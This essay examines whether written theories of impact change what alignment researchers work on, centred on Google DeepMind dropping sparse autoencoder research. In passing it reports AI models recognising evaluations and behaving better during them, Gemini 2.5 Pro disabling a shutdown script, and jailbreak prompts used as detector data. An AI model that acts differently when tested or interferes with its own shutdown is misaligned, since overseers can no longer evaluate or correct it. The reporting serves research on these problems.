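# Does Writing Down a Theory of Impact Change What Alignment Researchers Work On?

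## What a theory of impact is and what would show that it changed a choice

AI alignment researchers try to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend and to keep them from causing serious harm. Much of their work concerns systems more capable than any that exist yet, so they rarely see whether a project helped. Many instead write an account of how they expect it to help, called a theory of impact. The older term for this, "theory of change", comes from the evaluation of American community programmes. Carol Weiss used it in 1995 for a description of all the steps leading to a programme's long-term goals. Charities, aid agencies and government departments now routinely write such accounts.

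It is much less clear whether the writing affects what anyone works on. A researcher who notices a hole in their theory of impact and drops the project may have written much the same document as one who wrote it to justify a project they had already chosen. Nobody appears to have randomly assigned alignment researchers to write a theory of impact or not and then compared their projects. The available evidence is indirect and consists of documented cases, researchers' own testimony, and studies of scientists and company founders who had to do something similar.

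### The parts of a theory of impact

Effective Thesis' *Theory of Change for High Impact Research*, a guide for students choosing a research topic, divides a theory of change into a goal, the outcomes that must come before it (usually someone acting differently), the research outputs, and the assumptions behind each step. The chain from output to goal is the impact pathway.

Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) count an assumption as important if its negation would lead to significant changes in the plan. Their paper, *Assumption-Based Planning*, describes a method they developed at the research institute RAND for the US Army. In a later book with the same title, Dewar calls such assumptions "load-bearing". For a research project, a load-bearing assumption is one whose failure would remove the reason for doing the project, however likely the assumption is to hold. A dinner for two depends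 on both people turning up, whether it is for a spouse's birthday, when both almost certainly will, or a first date, when one might not.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Google DeepMind team picks its work, and it provides an example from alignment. The team wants to evaluate how well aligned future models are. Models that recognise a test may behave better during it, so one project looks for ways to suppress that recognition. Spelled out, the pathway runs from a technique that suppresses recognition, to tests that bring out the model's ordinary behaviour, to developers who find and fix bad behaviour before release. The load-bearing assumption is that a model which no longer recognises the test will act as it would in real use. If the technique only confuses the model, the test results mean little and the project no longer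 serves its purpose. Low cost would help but isn't load-bearing, since developers might well pay for an expensive technique before a major release.

### Thinking, writing, showing and testing

"Having a theory of impact" can mean thinking about impact, writing the thinking down, showing it to critics, or testing one of its assumptions. People who recommend the exercise tend to recommend all four together. That makes it hard to attribute any effect to the writing itself, because a failed test can end a project whether or not anyone wrote the theory down first.

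Writing adds something fixed that other people can read. Dewar recommends giving an outsider a list of assumptions, with the caveat that it includes every load-bearing one the planners could think of, and reports that this turns up some of the most critical hidden assumptions. In late 2000, Dewar's team suggested to a manufacturing company's head of planning that its plans assumed the economic boom would continue. The planner was taken aback, then agreed that a downturn deserved some thought. The company already had its plans in writing, but outside readers spotted the problem. The market also turned before the company had fully considered the possibility, so the example shows a smaller surprise rather than a different decision. Dewar's military example is better evidence of a changed decision. In 1987 the team found that a proposed doctrine took America's lead in long-range weapons for granted,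 and the Army changed the doctrine to address this assumption.

Discussion can also be useful without changing any project. *Impact stories for model internals* describes a session at a 2023 workshop for AI researchers, built around a list of eleven ways studying a model's internal workings might reduce risk. Participants chose the ones that excited them, then discussed what success would look like and how it might fail. The organiser learned more about what motivated people and was surprised by how much their reasons varied. The write-up doesn't mention anyone dropping or changing a project. Many participants were already keen on this kind of work, and they were asked only which reason for it they liked best.

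Testing is different because it can produce a negative result. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) describes starting from a theory of change, then choosing a "North Star", the real goal, which usually can't be measured yet. Researchers then choose a "proxy task", an objective task that they can measure today and that should track progress towards the North Star. Nanda recommends this because researchers can very easily fool themselves, and even a true finding may be useless. For open-ended exploration, the team aims to check in after two weeks and look for a task that would validate what it has found. When a group working this way abandons something, the cause could be the written theory or the disappointing result. The same team's decision about sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a network's activity into understandable parts, raises this problem.

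### How writing could reverse a choice

The numbers in this example are invented. A team is thinking of spending a year on a tool that detects deception from a model's internal activity. Intuition puts the project's value at 20, in whatever units the team uses for good done. An alternative project is worth 12. Then somebody writes out the chain, and it turns out that the tool is worth 100 if three assumptions hold and nothing if any of them fails:

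- Speed: the tool runs fast enough to watch every conversation (probability 0.6).
- Adoption: a developer installs it (0.5).
- Trace: deception leaves the same internal trace in different models (0.3).

If the assumptions are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the project's expected value is 9 and the team should switch to the alternative. The intuitive estimate of 20 implied a one-in-five chance that all three hold, which is hard to defend once the three probabilities are listed.

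There is something better than either project, though. Suppose the team settles the trace question before committing. With probability 0.3 the trace exists, the remaining chance of success is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the tool is now worth 30, so the team builds it. With probability 0.7 there is no trace and the team takes the 12. The value of starting with the test is 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 12 = 17.4, before its cost. The team should be willing to pay up to 5.4 for it. The same sum works for the other two assumptions:

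| Assumption tested first | Tool's value if it holds | Value of testing first | Gain over the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (0.6) | 15 | 13.8 | 1.8 |
| Adoption (0.5) | 18 | 15 | 3 |
| Trace (0.3) | 30 | 17.4 | 5.4 |

So if the tests take equally long, the team should begin with the assumption most likely to fail. When they don't, as is usual, Steinhardt's *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* recommends starting with whatever is most informative per unit of time, at least for projects whose parts must all succeed. If one phone call would settle the question of adoption and the trace would take a month, the team should make the call first. Steinhardt used to do the easy parts first, and would then hit an obstacle in the hard part that meant scrapping the whole plan.

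The 9 isn't very trustworthy, because small changes in the probabilities can change which project looks better. Raising the trace probability from 0.3 to 0.4 makes the two projects tie at 12, and raising all three probabilities by 0.1 makes the tool worth 16.8, which puts it well ahead. Few researchers can tell a 0.3 from a 0.4 in their own beliefs. Steinhardt admits that the figures in the essay's examples are "completely made up" and in practice sorts tasks into rough buckets.

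Assuming that the steps are independent is a bigger problem. A developer is more likely to install the tool if the trace is real, so adoption and trace should be correlated. If the three probabilities stay the same but the assumptions can depend on one another in any way, the project's value can be anywhere from 0 to 30. The correct calculation multiplies the probability of each step given that the earlier ones succeeded. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky argues that people do this badly even when they know they should. He gives the example of the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each 50%, and arrived at about 2%. After Trump had passed four stages, the same method implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, while prediction markets stood at 74%. Yudkowsky adds that people favour middling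 probabilities, so a sceptic can make almost anything look hopeless by listing more stages. Readers objected that good forecasters routinely break questions into stages. They have a point, since the multiplication is sound and the errors come from the probabilities people choose.

A chain can also leave out other routes to the goal. If the tool also has a 5% chance of delivering the full 100 in some unlisted way when the main chain fails, its value rises from 9 to 13.55, which is higher than the alternative's. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) warn against demanding that every project show a direct link to preventing a failure. Accidents in complex systems have many interacting causes, and research can help by making safety features cheaper or by improving a field's safety culture, though much of that work would be scored at zero under a strict chain.

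The team broke the tool's path to impact into a chain of steps but gave the alternative a single round number. If breaking a project into steps tends to lower its score, the comparison is also biased against the tool, regardless of the merits of either project. The team needs to write out a chain for the alternative before it can compare the 9 and the 12.

Changing the estimates affects the choice of test less than the choice of project. Trace is still the best assumption to check first even if the payoff is 200 and the tool is worth 18, because the ranking depends on which link is weakest and hardly at all on the total.

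### What advocates promise

Effective Thesis's guide describes a theory of change as one of the most important ways to increase the impact of any thesis. A theory of change is supposed to help students choose topics likely to matter in practice, and "pivot" when every step rests on highly uncertain assumptions. The guide supports this with hypothetical students. Its AI example begins with a thesis on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a neural network computes its answers. In the improved version, the thesis compares safety protocols for an unnamed company. That would be a large change of direction, but the guide presents it as better wording and cites nobody who made it. The final version adds that the student will gain skills and contacts even if the company ignores the results. This is true of nearly any thesis, so it gives no reason to prefer one topic to another.

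Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains people to found charities, made a similar case in a 2023 post. It compared a theory of change to a builder's blueprint and argued that charities need one more than businesses need a business model, because an ineffective charity can survive for years while a bad business runs out of revenue. The argument is plausible and applies at least as well to alignment research. The post's evidence is a young charity's diagram and a prediction that the charity's staff will now be more likely to make sure the right people read their research. Charity Entrepreneurship had no theory of change on its own website until the day of the post. It reported that writing one had reinforced the importance of some external evaluations, which it had already planned.

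Advocates usually explain why the exercise ought to improve choices without showing a choice that it changed. Dewar and colleagues were more candid about their own method. They wrote that following a single plan over time can't "prove" a planning method works "unless there is a competing parallel plan". They instead judged the method a success because planners found it useful, but planners can find a method useful without changing what they do.

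### Five checks for a changed choice

A written theory of impact could lead researchers to drop a project, redirect it by changing its aim or method, or start a new one. The theory changed the choice only if, without it, they would have made that change later or not at all, so stopping a doomed project six months early counts.

The UK Government's *Magenta Book* (2026), its guidance on evaluating public policy, says any impact evaluation should ask what changed, by how much, and how much of the change the intervention caused. The last question is hard because nobody can observe what would have happened without the intervention. SQW's *Maradona, the Magenta Book and the counterfactual*, a consultancy's explainer, gives the example of a business that grows after receiving advice but might have grown anyway, by another route or because the market picked up. A research team that writes a pathway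 and then changes course might also have done so anyway, and five questions help to narrow down what happened.

1. Did the team write the pathway before it made the decision? A cause has to come before its effect. BetterEvaluation, a reference site for evaluators, calls this kind of requirement a hoop test: failing it eliminates an explanation, while passing it proves nothing. Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* collects 19 arguments for a field in which Nanda was already working, so it can't explain why Nanda entered it. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* supplies a short theory of change for pragmatic interpretability, the approach Nanda's team had adopted. A reviewer's summary of existing work is no evidence that the sentence guided anyone.

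2. Does the team's explanation of its decision depend on the pathway? Take the document in which the team argued for the change and delete the pathway. If the argument still stands, the pathway was probably decoration. The best find would be a memo from the time naming an assumption, reporting that it failed and ending the project for that reason. Recollections written years later are worth less.

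3. What else changed at the time? New results, new models, money and staff can each redirect a team without help from any document. Steinhardt went from little progress in over a year to finishing a project every four months after adopting the approach described above, and adds that other changes contributed. Nanda says the work on suppressing test recognition became possible only recently, once models were capable enough to show the behaviour. Any team might have turned to it then.

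4. Did similar teams without a written pathway do the same? They are the nearest thing to the parallel plan that Dewar and colleagues wanted. If several groups left a method in the same year and only one had written a theory, the theory explains little. The comparison is rough, because teams read one another's papers and a pathway published by one can influence the rest. Randomised trials with company founders handle this better, though founders are not alignment researchers.

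5. Did the work itself change? A new mission statement costs almost nothing. Different experiments, abandoned code and people moved to other projects are harder to fake. Hendrycks and Mazeika offer "X-Risk Sheets", a form for analysing how a safety paper bears on existential risk. A researcher who fills one in for a finished paper may choose the next topic differently, but that would have to show up in the next paper.

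These checks can only detect changes, but writing a theory of impact can be useful without producing one. A team may write out its pathway to impact, check it carefully for weaknesses, find the project sound and continue. From outside, that team is very hard to distinguish from one that never meant to reconsider. Published accounts also overrepresent changes of direction, because these make better blog posts than decisions to continue, so counting them can't show how often writing a theory of impact leads to a change.

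## Dropping a project: sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it was "deprioritising" basic research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which had taken up much of its previous year. In the announcement, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe the team's hopes, its prediction, the experiment it ran and its reasons for stopping. That is enough detail to ask how much of the decision came from the team's theory and how much from the experiment.

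### What a sparse autoencoder does

Each layer of a language model turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers called activations. A single activation is usually hard to interpret because it tends to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that the model uses more concepts than it has numbers, so it stores each concept as a direction, meaning a pattern across the list. Only a few concepts are present at once, so the patterns can overlap without interfering much with each other.

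An SAE tries to recover those patterns. Given a list of activations x, it learns an approximation

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

where b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction, and each z, called a latent, measures how strongly that direction is present. Training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus λ × (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ), a penalty for using latents. A larger λ means fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. In a typical setup, which Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) use in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the list has 2,304 numbers and the SAE has 73,728 latents, of which somewhere between 80 and 320 are active at a time. Researchers then read the texts on which a latent is active and try to name it. Early SAEs had latents for DNA sequences and legal terminology.

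A linear probe is much simpler than an SAE. Researchers collect examples labelled as having or lacking some property, then fit one weight to each number in the activations so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. The probe only finds properties they thought to look for. An SAE needs no labels, which was much of its appeal.

### From a hope to a prediction

Neel Nanda, who runs the DeepMind team, described the early hope for SAEs in an exchange with Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic. SAEs would find things nobody had thought to look for, represent them crisply, and ideally break down a model's activity completely. A complete breakdown would help make AI safer because developers could check it for deception and be confident they hadn't missed any. Later in 2025, Nanda said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that interpretability wouldn't be able to give this kind of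 assurance.

The team's writing at the time was more modest. *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, which Nanda published in April 2024, lists the team's two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on SAEs. The summary doesn't explain how either goal would reduce the risk from AI. Much of the work aimed to reconstruct activations more accurately with the same number of active latents. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues reported a "Pareto improvement" over the usual way of training SAEs.

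By late 2025 the team regarded this way of measuring progress as a significant tactical error. The big question was whether SAEs could make any activation understandable, and the team felt it had learned little about that in the six months after Anthropic's October 2023 paper set off the wave of interest. A perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful, but nobody expected one, and nobody knew how much error was tolerable or what reducing it somewhat would make possible.

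Korznikov and colleagues have since shown that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well and still miss most of the features behind them. They built artificial activations out of 3,200 known features so that they could check which ones an SAE had found. In their more realistic setting, all four SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, which would normally be considered decent. But three of them found only 7–9% of the features, and the best found 43%. The SAEs picked up the most common features and missed nearly all the rare ones. That is discouraging for anyone hoping to use SAEs to catch deception, which is probably rare.

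The team eventually looked for a harder test. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals, they should already make possible something that was difficult without them. They wanted a task that other people cared about, that could be scored objectively, and on which SAEs might have an advantage. They chose detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts that contain a "jailbreak", text designed to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. The detector would have to handle jailbreaks that weren't in its training data.

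The argument that SAEs would do well at this because they find the model's concepts had several steps. It assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of a few basic concepts, such as danger and violence, and that a good SAE would give each of those concepts its own latent or small cluster of latents. A probe limited to a few latents would then have to rely on the concepts that mattered, while an ordinary probe, with thousands of weights to set, could also fit accidental patterns in the training data. So the SAE-based probe should generalise better to new kinds of prompt.

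### The harmful-intent test

The team trained probes on Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, using 4,046 prompts. The harmful prompts came from the HarmBench collection and the harmless ones from Alpaca. The team used another 1,014 prompts of the same kind for validation, then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other collections, with two jailbreaks that had been kept out of training. They also included innocuous prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction, so a probe couldn't succeed just by spotting alarming words.

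They scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gets 0.5. The ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 in both training and validation, and 0.999 on the new prompts. A probe using a single latent couldn't fit the training data, but one using about 20 could. The larger probe was also almost perfect on fresh prompts of the familiar kind, but it did distinctly worse on the new ones, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

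The researchers suspected that their SAEs had seen too little chat data, so they trained new SAEs on conversations, fine-tuned existing ones, reset some of the latents and added the probe's own prompts to the training data. Fine-tuning closed about half the gap to the linear probe. The other variations made no clear difference.

They also trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations instead of the original activations. With the original SAEs, this lowered the probe's score by only 0.0018 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on new ones. The reconstructions evidently lost some information that mattered for generalising.

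SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to detect question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by relying on punctuation. The team cleaned up the data before the final comparison, which presumably helped the linear probe too. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the comparison against SAEs.

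### 113 more datasets

One task might have been a bad fit. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried SAE probes on 113 classification datasets, ranging from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. The paper is far broader than the DeepMind work but not independent of it, since Nanda was the senior author and Rajamanoharan a co-author.

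They imagined a practitioner who already has five standard methods, including logistic regression (a common type of linear probe) and a small neural network, and asked whether adding SAE probes would help. For each dataset, the practitioner chose the method that did best on validation data, then used it on the test data. This guards against the easy mistake of trying many SAEs and reporting the one that happened to do best on the test data. With SAE probes available, the practitioner chose one for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly.

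That result came from plentiful, balanced data, where nobody expected SAEs to do especially well. Ready-made concepts should be most useful when the data are poor, so Kantamneni and colleagues cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class much rarer than the other, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes gave no advantage on average in any of these conditions. They also often did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed in kind from the training data.

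In one such case, the probe had to tell whether a sentence mentioned a living room. A single latent, which an automatic labelling system described as "mentions of living rooms", scored 0.99 on English sentences. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its score fell to 0.64, and the latent that had been active on the English phrase did not activate at all on the French one. Anyone relying on the label would have wrongly concluded that the latent represented the concept.

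Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this approach raised the SAE probes' win rate from 2.2% of datasets to 19.6%, but only against baselines that used just the last token. When the baselines also used the whole prompt, the win rate fell to 8.7%.

They also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Probing performance improved at most slightly over that period, and the trend wasn't statistically significant, even though designers had been improving reconstruction and sparsity. This is probably the best support for the team's regret about 2024, because it shows that the measures the team was improving had little to do with performance on these tasks.

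### What the team decided

Smith and colleagues found their own result "disheartening" but didn't think it justified a change of direction by itself. They also pointed to other groups' poor results using SAEs to remove knowledge from a model or steer its behaviour. SAEs' successes in fair comparisons were mostly in niche or contrived settings. SAEs also had known flaws, such as "absorption", where a specialised latent activates in place of a broader one that ought to be active. Smith and colleagues argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat other methods.

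So the team stopped prioritising basic SAE research and turned to other topics, including comparisons between related models, models trained to deceive, and models that reason at length before answering. It said it might return to it if someone made real progress on the core problems. It also guessed that the field had put too much effort into SAEs.

"Dropped" is a slightly strong word, because the team stopped treating better SAEs as its main research goal but went on making them for other people. In December 2025, according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAEs, the same team released Gemma Scope 2, a set of SAEs and related tools covering every layer of ten models. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that basic SAE research is still a low priority and that the tools are for the community. In the technical paper, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) say they made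 the release because of a surge of recent work using SAEs.

### Did the test follow from the theory?

Marks objected that probing with a few latents doesn't test whether SAEs represent concepts crisply or completely. Even if an SAE decomposed a model's activity perfectly, Marks would not expect a probe on a handful of its latents to generalise much better than an ordinary probe. The experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts. That is an interesting question, and Marks was glad someone had looked at it, but it isn't mainly about SAEs.

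Smith and colleagues had conceded much of this in the announcement. With hindsight, they were "a lot more confused" about whether even an optimal SAE should do better. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, and a perfect SAE would have latents for accidental patterns as well as important ones, so a sparse probe could just as easily pick the wrong ones.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the team was initially 50% confident that SAEs find a model's real concepts. If SAEs that do so would win the test 80% of the time, and SAEs that don't would win 10% of the time, losing should lower that confidence to 18%. If Marks is right and even excellent SAEs would win only 30% of the time, losing should lower it only to 44%.

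Nanda replied that the decision had never rested on this test alone. Several attempts at useful tasks had failed, the team had found many flaws, and the successes felt contrived. In the invented example, five independent failures of the weaker kind would lower the belief from 50% to 22%, so several weak results can together shift a belief as much as one strong test. But the actual failures may not have been independent. Nanda worked on two of the probing studies, and another member of the team, Arthur Conmy, co-wrote the paper on removing knowledge. More importantly, if performance on useful tasks is generally a poor guide to whether an SAE has found the right concepts, all five failures share that weakness and together are weaker evidence than they seem.

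Nanda also argued that harmful intent is something people want to detect, so failing to help there counts against SAEs whatever the explanation. A result slightly below the linear probe's would have been acceptable, but a large gap suggested that the SAE hadn't found the right concepts, or that harmful intent wasn't one of the model's concepts at all. This is a fair defence of the decision, but it departs from the original theory, since an SAE could list a model's concepts perfectly and still be no use for detecting something that isn't one of them.

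Marks's objection is weaker against the probe on reconstructed activations, although neither of them brought up that probe in the exchange. It could use every direction in the reconstruction, so it didn't depend on harmful intent being simple. If the SAE had captured everything, the reconstruction would have matched the original and the probe would have lost nothing. It lost 0.048 on new prompts, so the SAEs missed information that mattered for a safety task. But the team already knew that the SAEs didn't reconstruct activations perfectly, so the result mostly measured the size of a known problem.

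Marks accepted many of Nanda's reasons but drew a different lesson from some of them, arguing that if a plain classifier beats an SAE, the task probably didn't need interpretability, and people should lower their hopes for interpretability in general, not just for SAEs. Marks had less to rethink after the bad news, having treated SAEs as a fancy kind of clustering and never counted on them to break a model down completely. Marks acknowledged that people who had seen SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety", which relies on exhaustive and accurate interpretability, probably did need to change their views a lot.

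So the same results mattered more or less depending on the theory of impact someone had started with. Marks's theory would also have suggested a different experiment. Marks thinks most of interpretability's value lies in overseeing a model's thinking when nobody has data that isolates the part they care about. One example is a classifier that relies on gender when guessing people's occupations from their biographies. Marks and colleagues used SAE latents to remove this reliance without any labelled data that separated gender from occupation. Deleting gendered words was later found to work well too, which Marks took as a sign that the task had been easier than it looked.

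After the exchange, Marks wrote two posts on choosing tasks. *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* argues that solving a problem nobody else can solve, even a toy one, is good evidence that an insight is real. *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* adds that if people can easily detect a problem from a model's behaviour, standard machine learning will usually handle it better than interpretability. Harmful prompts look like a poor choice by that rule, since labelled examples of them are easy to collect. Marks and Nanda agreed that practical tests were needed but disagreed about which ones were informative. A more carefully written pathway might have exposed that disagreement before anyone ran the experiment.

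### SAE research since the decision

Many researchers have kept working on SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, an October 2026 survey by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, covers 138 studies. They advise researchers who know what they want to detect to start with a well-tuned probe, and those who want to control a model's output to try simpler steering methods before using an SAE. This is close to the DeepMind team's eventual view. In one benchmark they describe, which tests whether a method can make a model answer in a chosen language, a simple steering method scored 84.5 and its SAE counterpart 42.3. The two used different layers of the model, so the SAE may not explain the whole gap. Lamsiyah and colleagues find SAEs more attractive for discovery, when a researcher wants one detailed set of features to explore across many questions.

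Some evidence supports that use. In an experiment that Nanda described to 80,000 Hours, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. A team with access to SAEs won easily. But the advantage may be smaller than it first appeared, since Marks noted in the exchange with Nanda that searching the training data by meaning had been a good alternative.

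Doubts about measurement have grown. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real language models while holding some of the parts that an SAE normally learns at random values, or close to them. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing a model's knowledge. Good scores on the standard tests therefore can't show that trained SAEs have learned anything, though this doesn't prove that they have learned nothing. The DeepMind team's complaint about reconstruction and sparsity now seems to apply to many of the field's tests, including some that were supposed to be closer to real use.

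### The written aim and the negative results

It isn't clear how much of the theory was written down before the decision. The 2024 update gives goals but doesn't explain how the work would achieve them, and Smith and colleagues published their full reasoning about generalisation alongside the results. They probably made the prediction beforehand, since people have little reason to invent a prediction that failed. But there is no earlier memo saying the team would stop if SAEs performed worse than probes.

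Nanda's own account suggests an even smaller role for the original theory. In *White-box Methods for AI Control*, a conversation from March 2025, Nanda recalled becoming pessimistic about perfectly deciphering a model before the team tried the harmful-intent task, and now called that goal "so hopeless". The original pathway depended on a complete breakdown of the model's activity, but the team carried on after Nanda stopped believing in it. Nanda's half-joking "next rationalization" for the work was that flawed SAEs might still be good enough for real tasks. The team stopped only after SAEs had done badly in experiments.

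Even if nobody had ever hoped for a complete list of a model's concepts, there would have been good reason to work on something else, because SAEs did worse than a method that needs far fewer resources on tasks that people care about. The claim that the field had over-invested depends more on that hope. Smith and colleagues thought that so much work on SAEs made most sense if SAEs might transform everything else in interpretability. A tool that is occasionally useful for cleaning up datasets can be worth having without justifying a year of a team's main effort.

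The team had other reasons to drop SAEs. Several groups published negative results at around the same time, and new reasoning models gave interpretability researchers new problems to work on. Doubts had been public since at least December 2024, when Nanda (2024) gave a talk, *Sparse Autoencoders*, on how well the method worked and its biggest problems. Anthropic offers a rough comparison. Nanda described it as keener than DeepMind's team on understanding models perfectly, and its researchers continued to develop close relatives of SAEs. But Anthropic had also seen slightly better results in its own probing test, so we can't separate the effect of its aim from the effect of its evidence.

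The team moved its research to other topics, and nine months later basic SAE research was still a low priority.

Most of the credit for the decision should go to the negative results, because the team thinks it would have struggled to reach the same conclusion with any confidence without proxy tasks. The broader aim of making AI safer still mattered, because it gave the researchers a reason to ask what SAEs were good for instead of continuing to improve reconstruction. Asking earlier might have saved them some months, although they first needed decent SAEs for a model of that size, and the ones they tested dated from 2024. But comparing a new method with a simple baseline is ordinary good practice in machine learning, and a team with no theory of impact could have run the same experiment and stopped for the same reason.

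## Redirecting a team: published changes of strategy

Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped prioritising one research topic, SAEs, in March 2025, and announced a much broader change in December. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the team moved, over about a year, from trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely to working on whatever would best help artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The team had always hoped that deep understanding of networks would eventually help AGI go well, but in practice it had mostly pursued the understanding itself.

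Announcements like this explain a decision after it has been made, when it is easy to write a tidy explanation. They are more useful if the same people published a theory of impact years earlier, because readers can compare the two. Nanda published a list of such theories in 2022. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published a complete pathway in 2017 and has changed strategy twice since.

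### How the DeepMind team now chooses projects

The team begins with everything it can think of that might help AGI go well. In a talk the day after the announcement, Nanda described three successive filters for this list: whether the team considers a problem essential, whether it suits interpretability researchers better than other people, and whether the team can study it on today's models. From what is left, the team picks a North Star, such as getting models to behave the same whether or not anyone is testing them, and then a proxy task that tracks progress toward it.

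The team's main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misalignment rate of 0% on Anthropic's usual alignment tests, because it had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on a prompt about being tested with those on a prompt about talking to a real user. When they subtracted the difference from the model's activations as it ran, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better than this simple method.

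When a project starts without a proxy task, the team picks a setting that looks useful under several theories of impact and lets researchers follow their curiosity until a check-in at two weeks, which ideally includes someone outside the project. If the researchers still have no suitable proxy task but want to continue, the team recommends allowing one extension with its own end date.

Researchers should try the simplest method first, whatever the project. The team did this when investigating why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving maths problems on a computer, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first, rather than resisting its operators as it had appeared to be. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied.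 They did not need to examine its activations, although that is an interpretability team's speciality.

These rules test some parts of a theory of impact much more strictly than others. A project that makes no progress on its proxy task can end within weeks. The theory of change usually stays the same throughout a project, and the team says it is what makes researchers confident that the work is worthwhile. Researchers are supposed to keep asking how the proxy could diverge from the real goal. For example, a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" would do very well on a benchmark but miss a model that lies strategically. But the procedure sets no deadline or test for the North Star. The team also admits that it doesn't reason from first principles for every project. It thinks about strategy periodically, picks promising areas, and looks for projects within them.

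### The reasons it gave

The team gave many reasons for changing course. One way to sort them is by whether they would also have persuaded a team that wanted to understand neural networks but had no particular interest in AI risk.

| Reason | Where it comes from | Would it persuade a team that only wanted understanding? |
|---|---|---|
| Making AGI go well doesn't require near-complete reverse-engineering | Impact analysis | No |
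| AGI may be only two to five years away, so work that pays off soon is especially valuable | Impact analysis | No |
| Many interpretability researchers already follow their curiosity, so one more adds less | Impact analysis | Probably not |
| Models now do things worth explaining, such as recognising tests | More capable models | Yes |
| Researchers can train a hidden goal into a model, then check whether a method finds it | Better experimental tools | Yes |
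| Most techniques struggle with large models, long reasoning and agents | More capable models | Yes |
| Reverse-engineering has made disappointing progress, and SAEs' errors show no sign of going away | Disappointing results | Yes |
| The useful applications so far have needed only partial understanding | Results, read in the light of impact | Partly |

The new models and disappointing results are enough to explain why the team stopped what it was doing, but not why it chose the work it did next. A team that only wanted understanding might have responded to the same disappointments by looking for a better way to decompose networks. The impact analysis gave this team a reason to do something else, so it probably influenced the choice of new work more than the timing of the change.

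The team itself ranks impact higher, writing that the strongest argument, as it now sees things, is that the new approach seems impactful. But that argument became the strongest only after the team had changed strategy, so it can't explain the change. The team also says it would work in roughly the same way toward other long-term, real-world goals, because feedback from experiments helps with most of them. Without the pathway, the announcement would therefore lose its case for particular projects, such as suppressing test recognition, but keep most of its case for proxy tasks.

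The change of strategy may have had other causes. The team works for a company that sells AI products, and the team itself raises the suspicion that it needed to prove itself useful to Google. It denies this and says it has a lot of freedom to pursue long-term impact. Outsiders can't check this, although suppressing a model's recognition that it is being tested would be a strange choice for a team mainly trying to please a product department. The team also credits several people with making the same points earlier, including Sam Marks, Jacob Steinhardt and its colleague Rohin Shah.

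Others reached a similar approach in different ways. Tan (2024), in *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, announced a comparable move a year before the DeepMind team did. Tan's explanation is mostly about personal interest. Tan wanted to understand a model's goals and beliefs, and cared about low-level mechanisms only if they helped with that. The Anthropic team behind the Sonnet work, led by Jack Lindsey, usually explores a puzzling behaviour until it understands it, and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. If this team can produce DeepMind's favourite example without DeepMind's procedure, the procedure can't be necessary for this kind of work.

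The team changed its work as well as its stated strategy. Besides the shutdown investigation, Nanda mentions reading through transcripts from Gemini 3's training to look for odd behaviour. Neither project would have fitted a programme of complete reverse-engineering.

### The 2022 list and the 2023 critique

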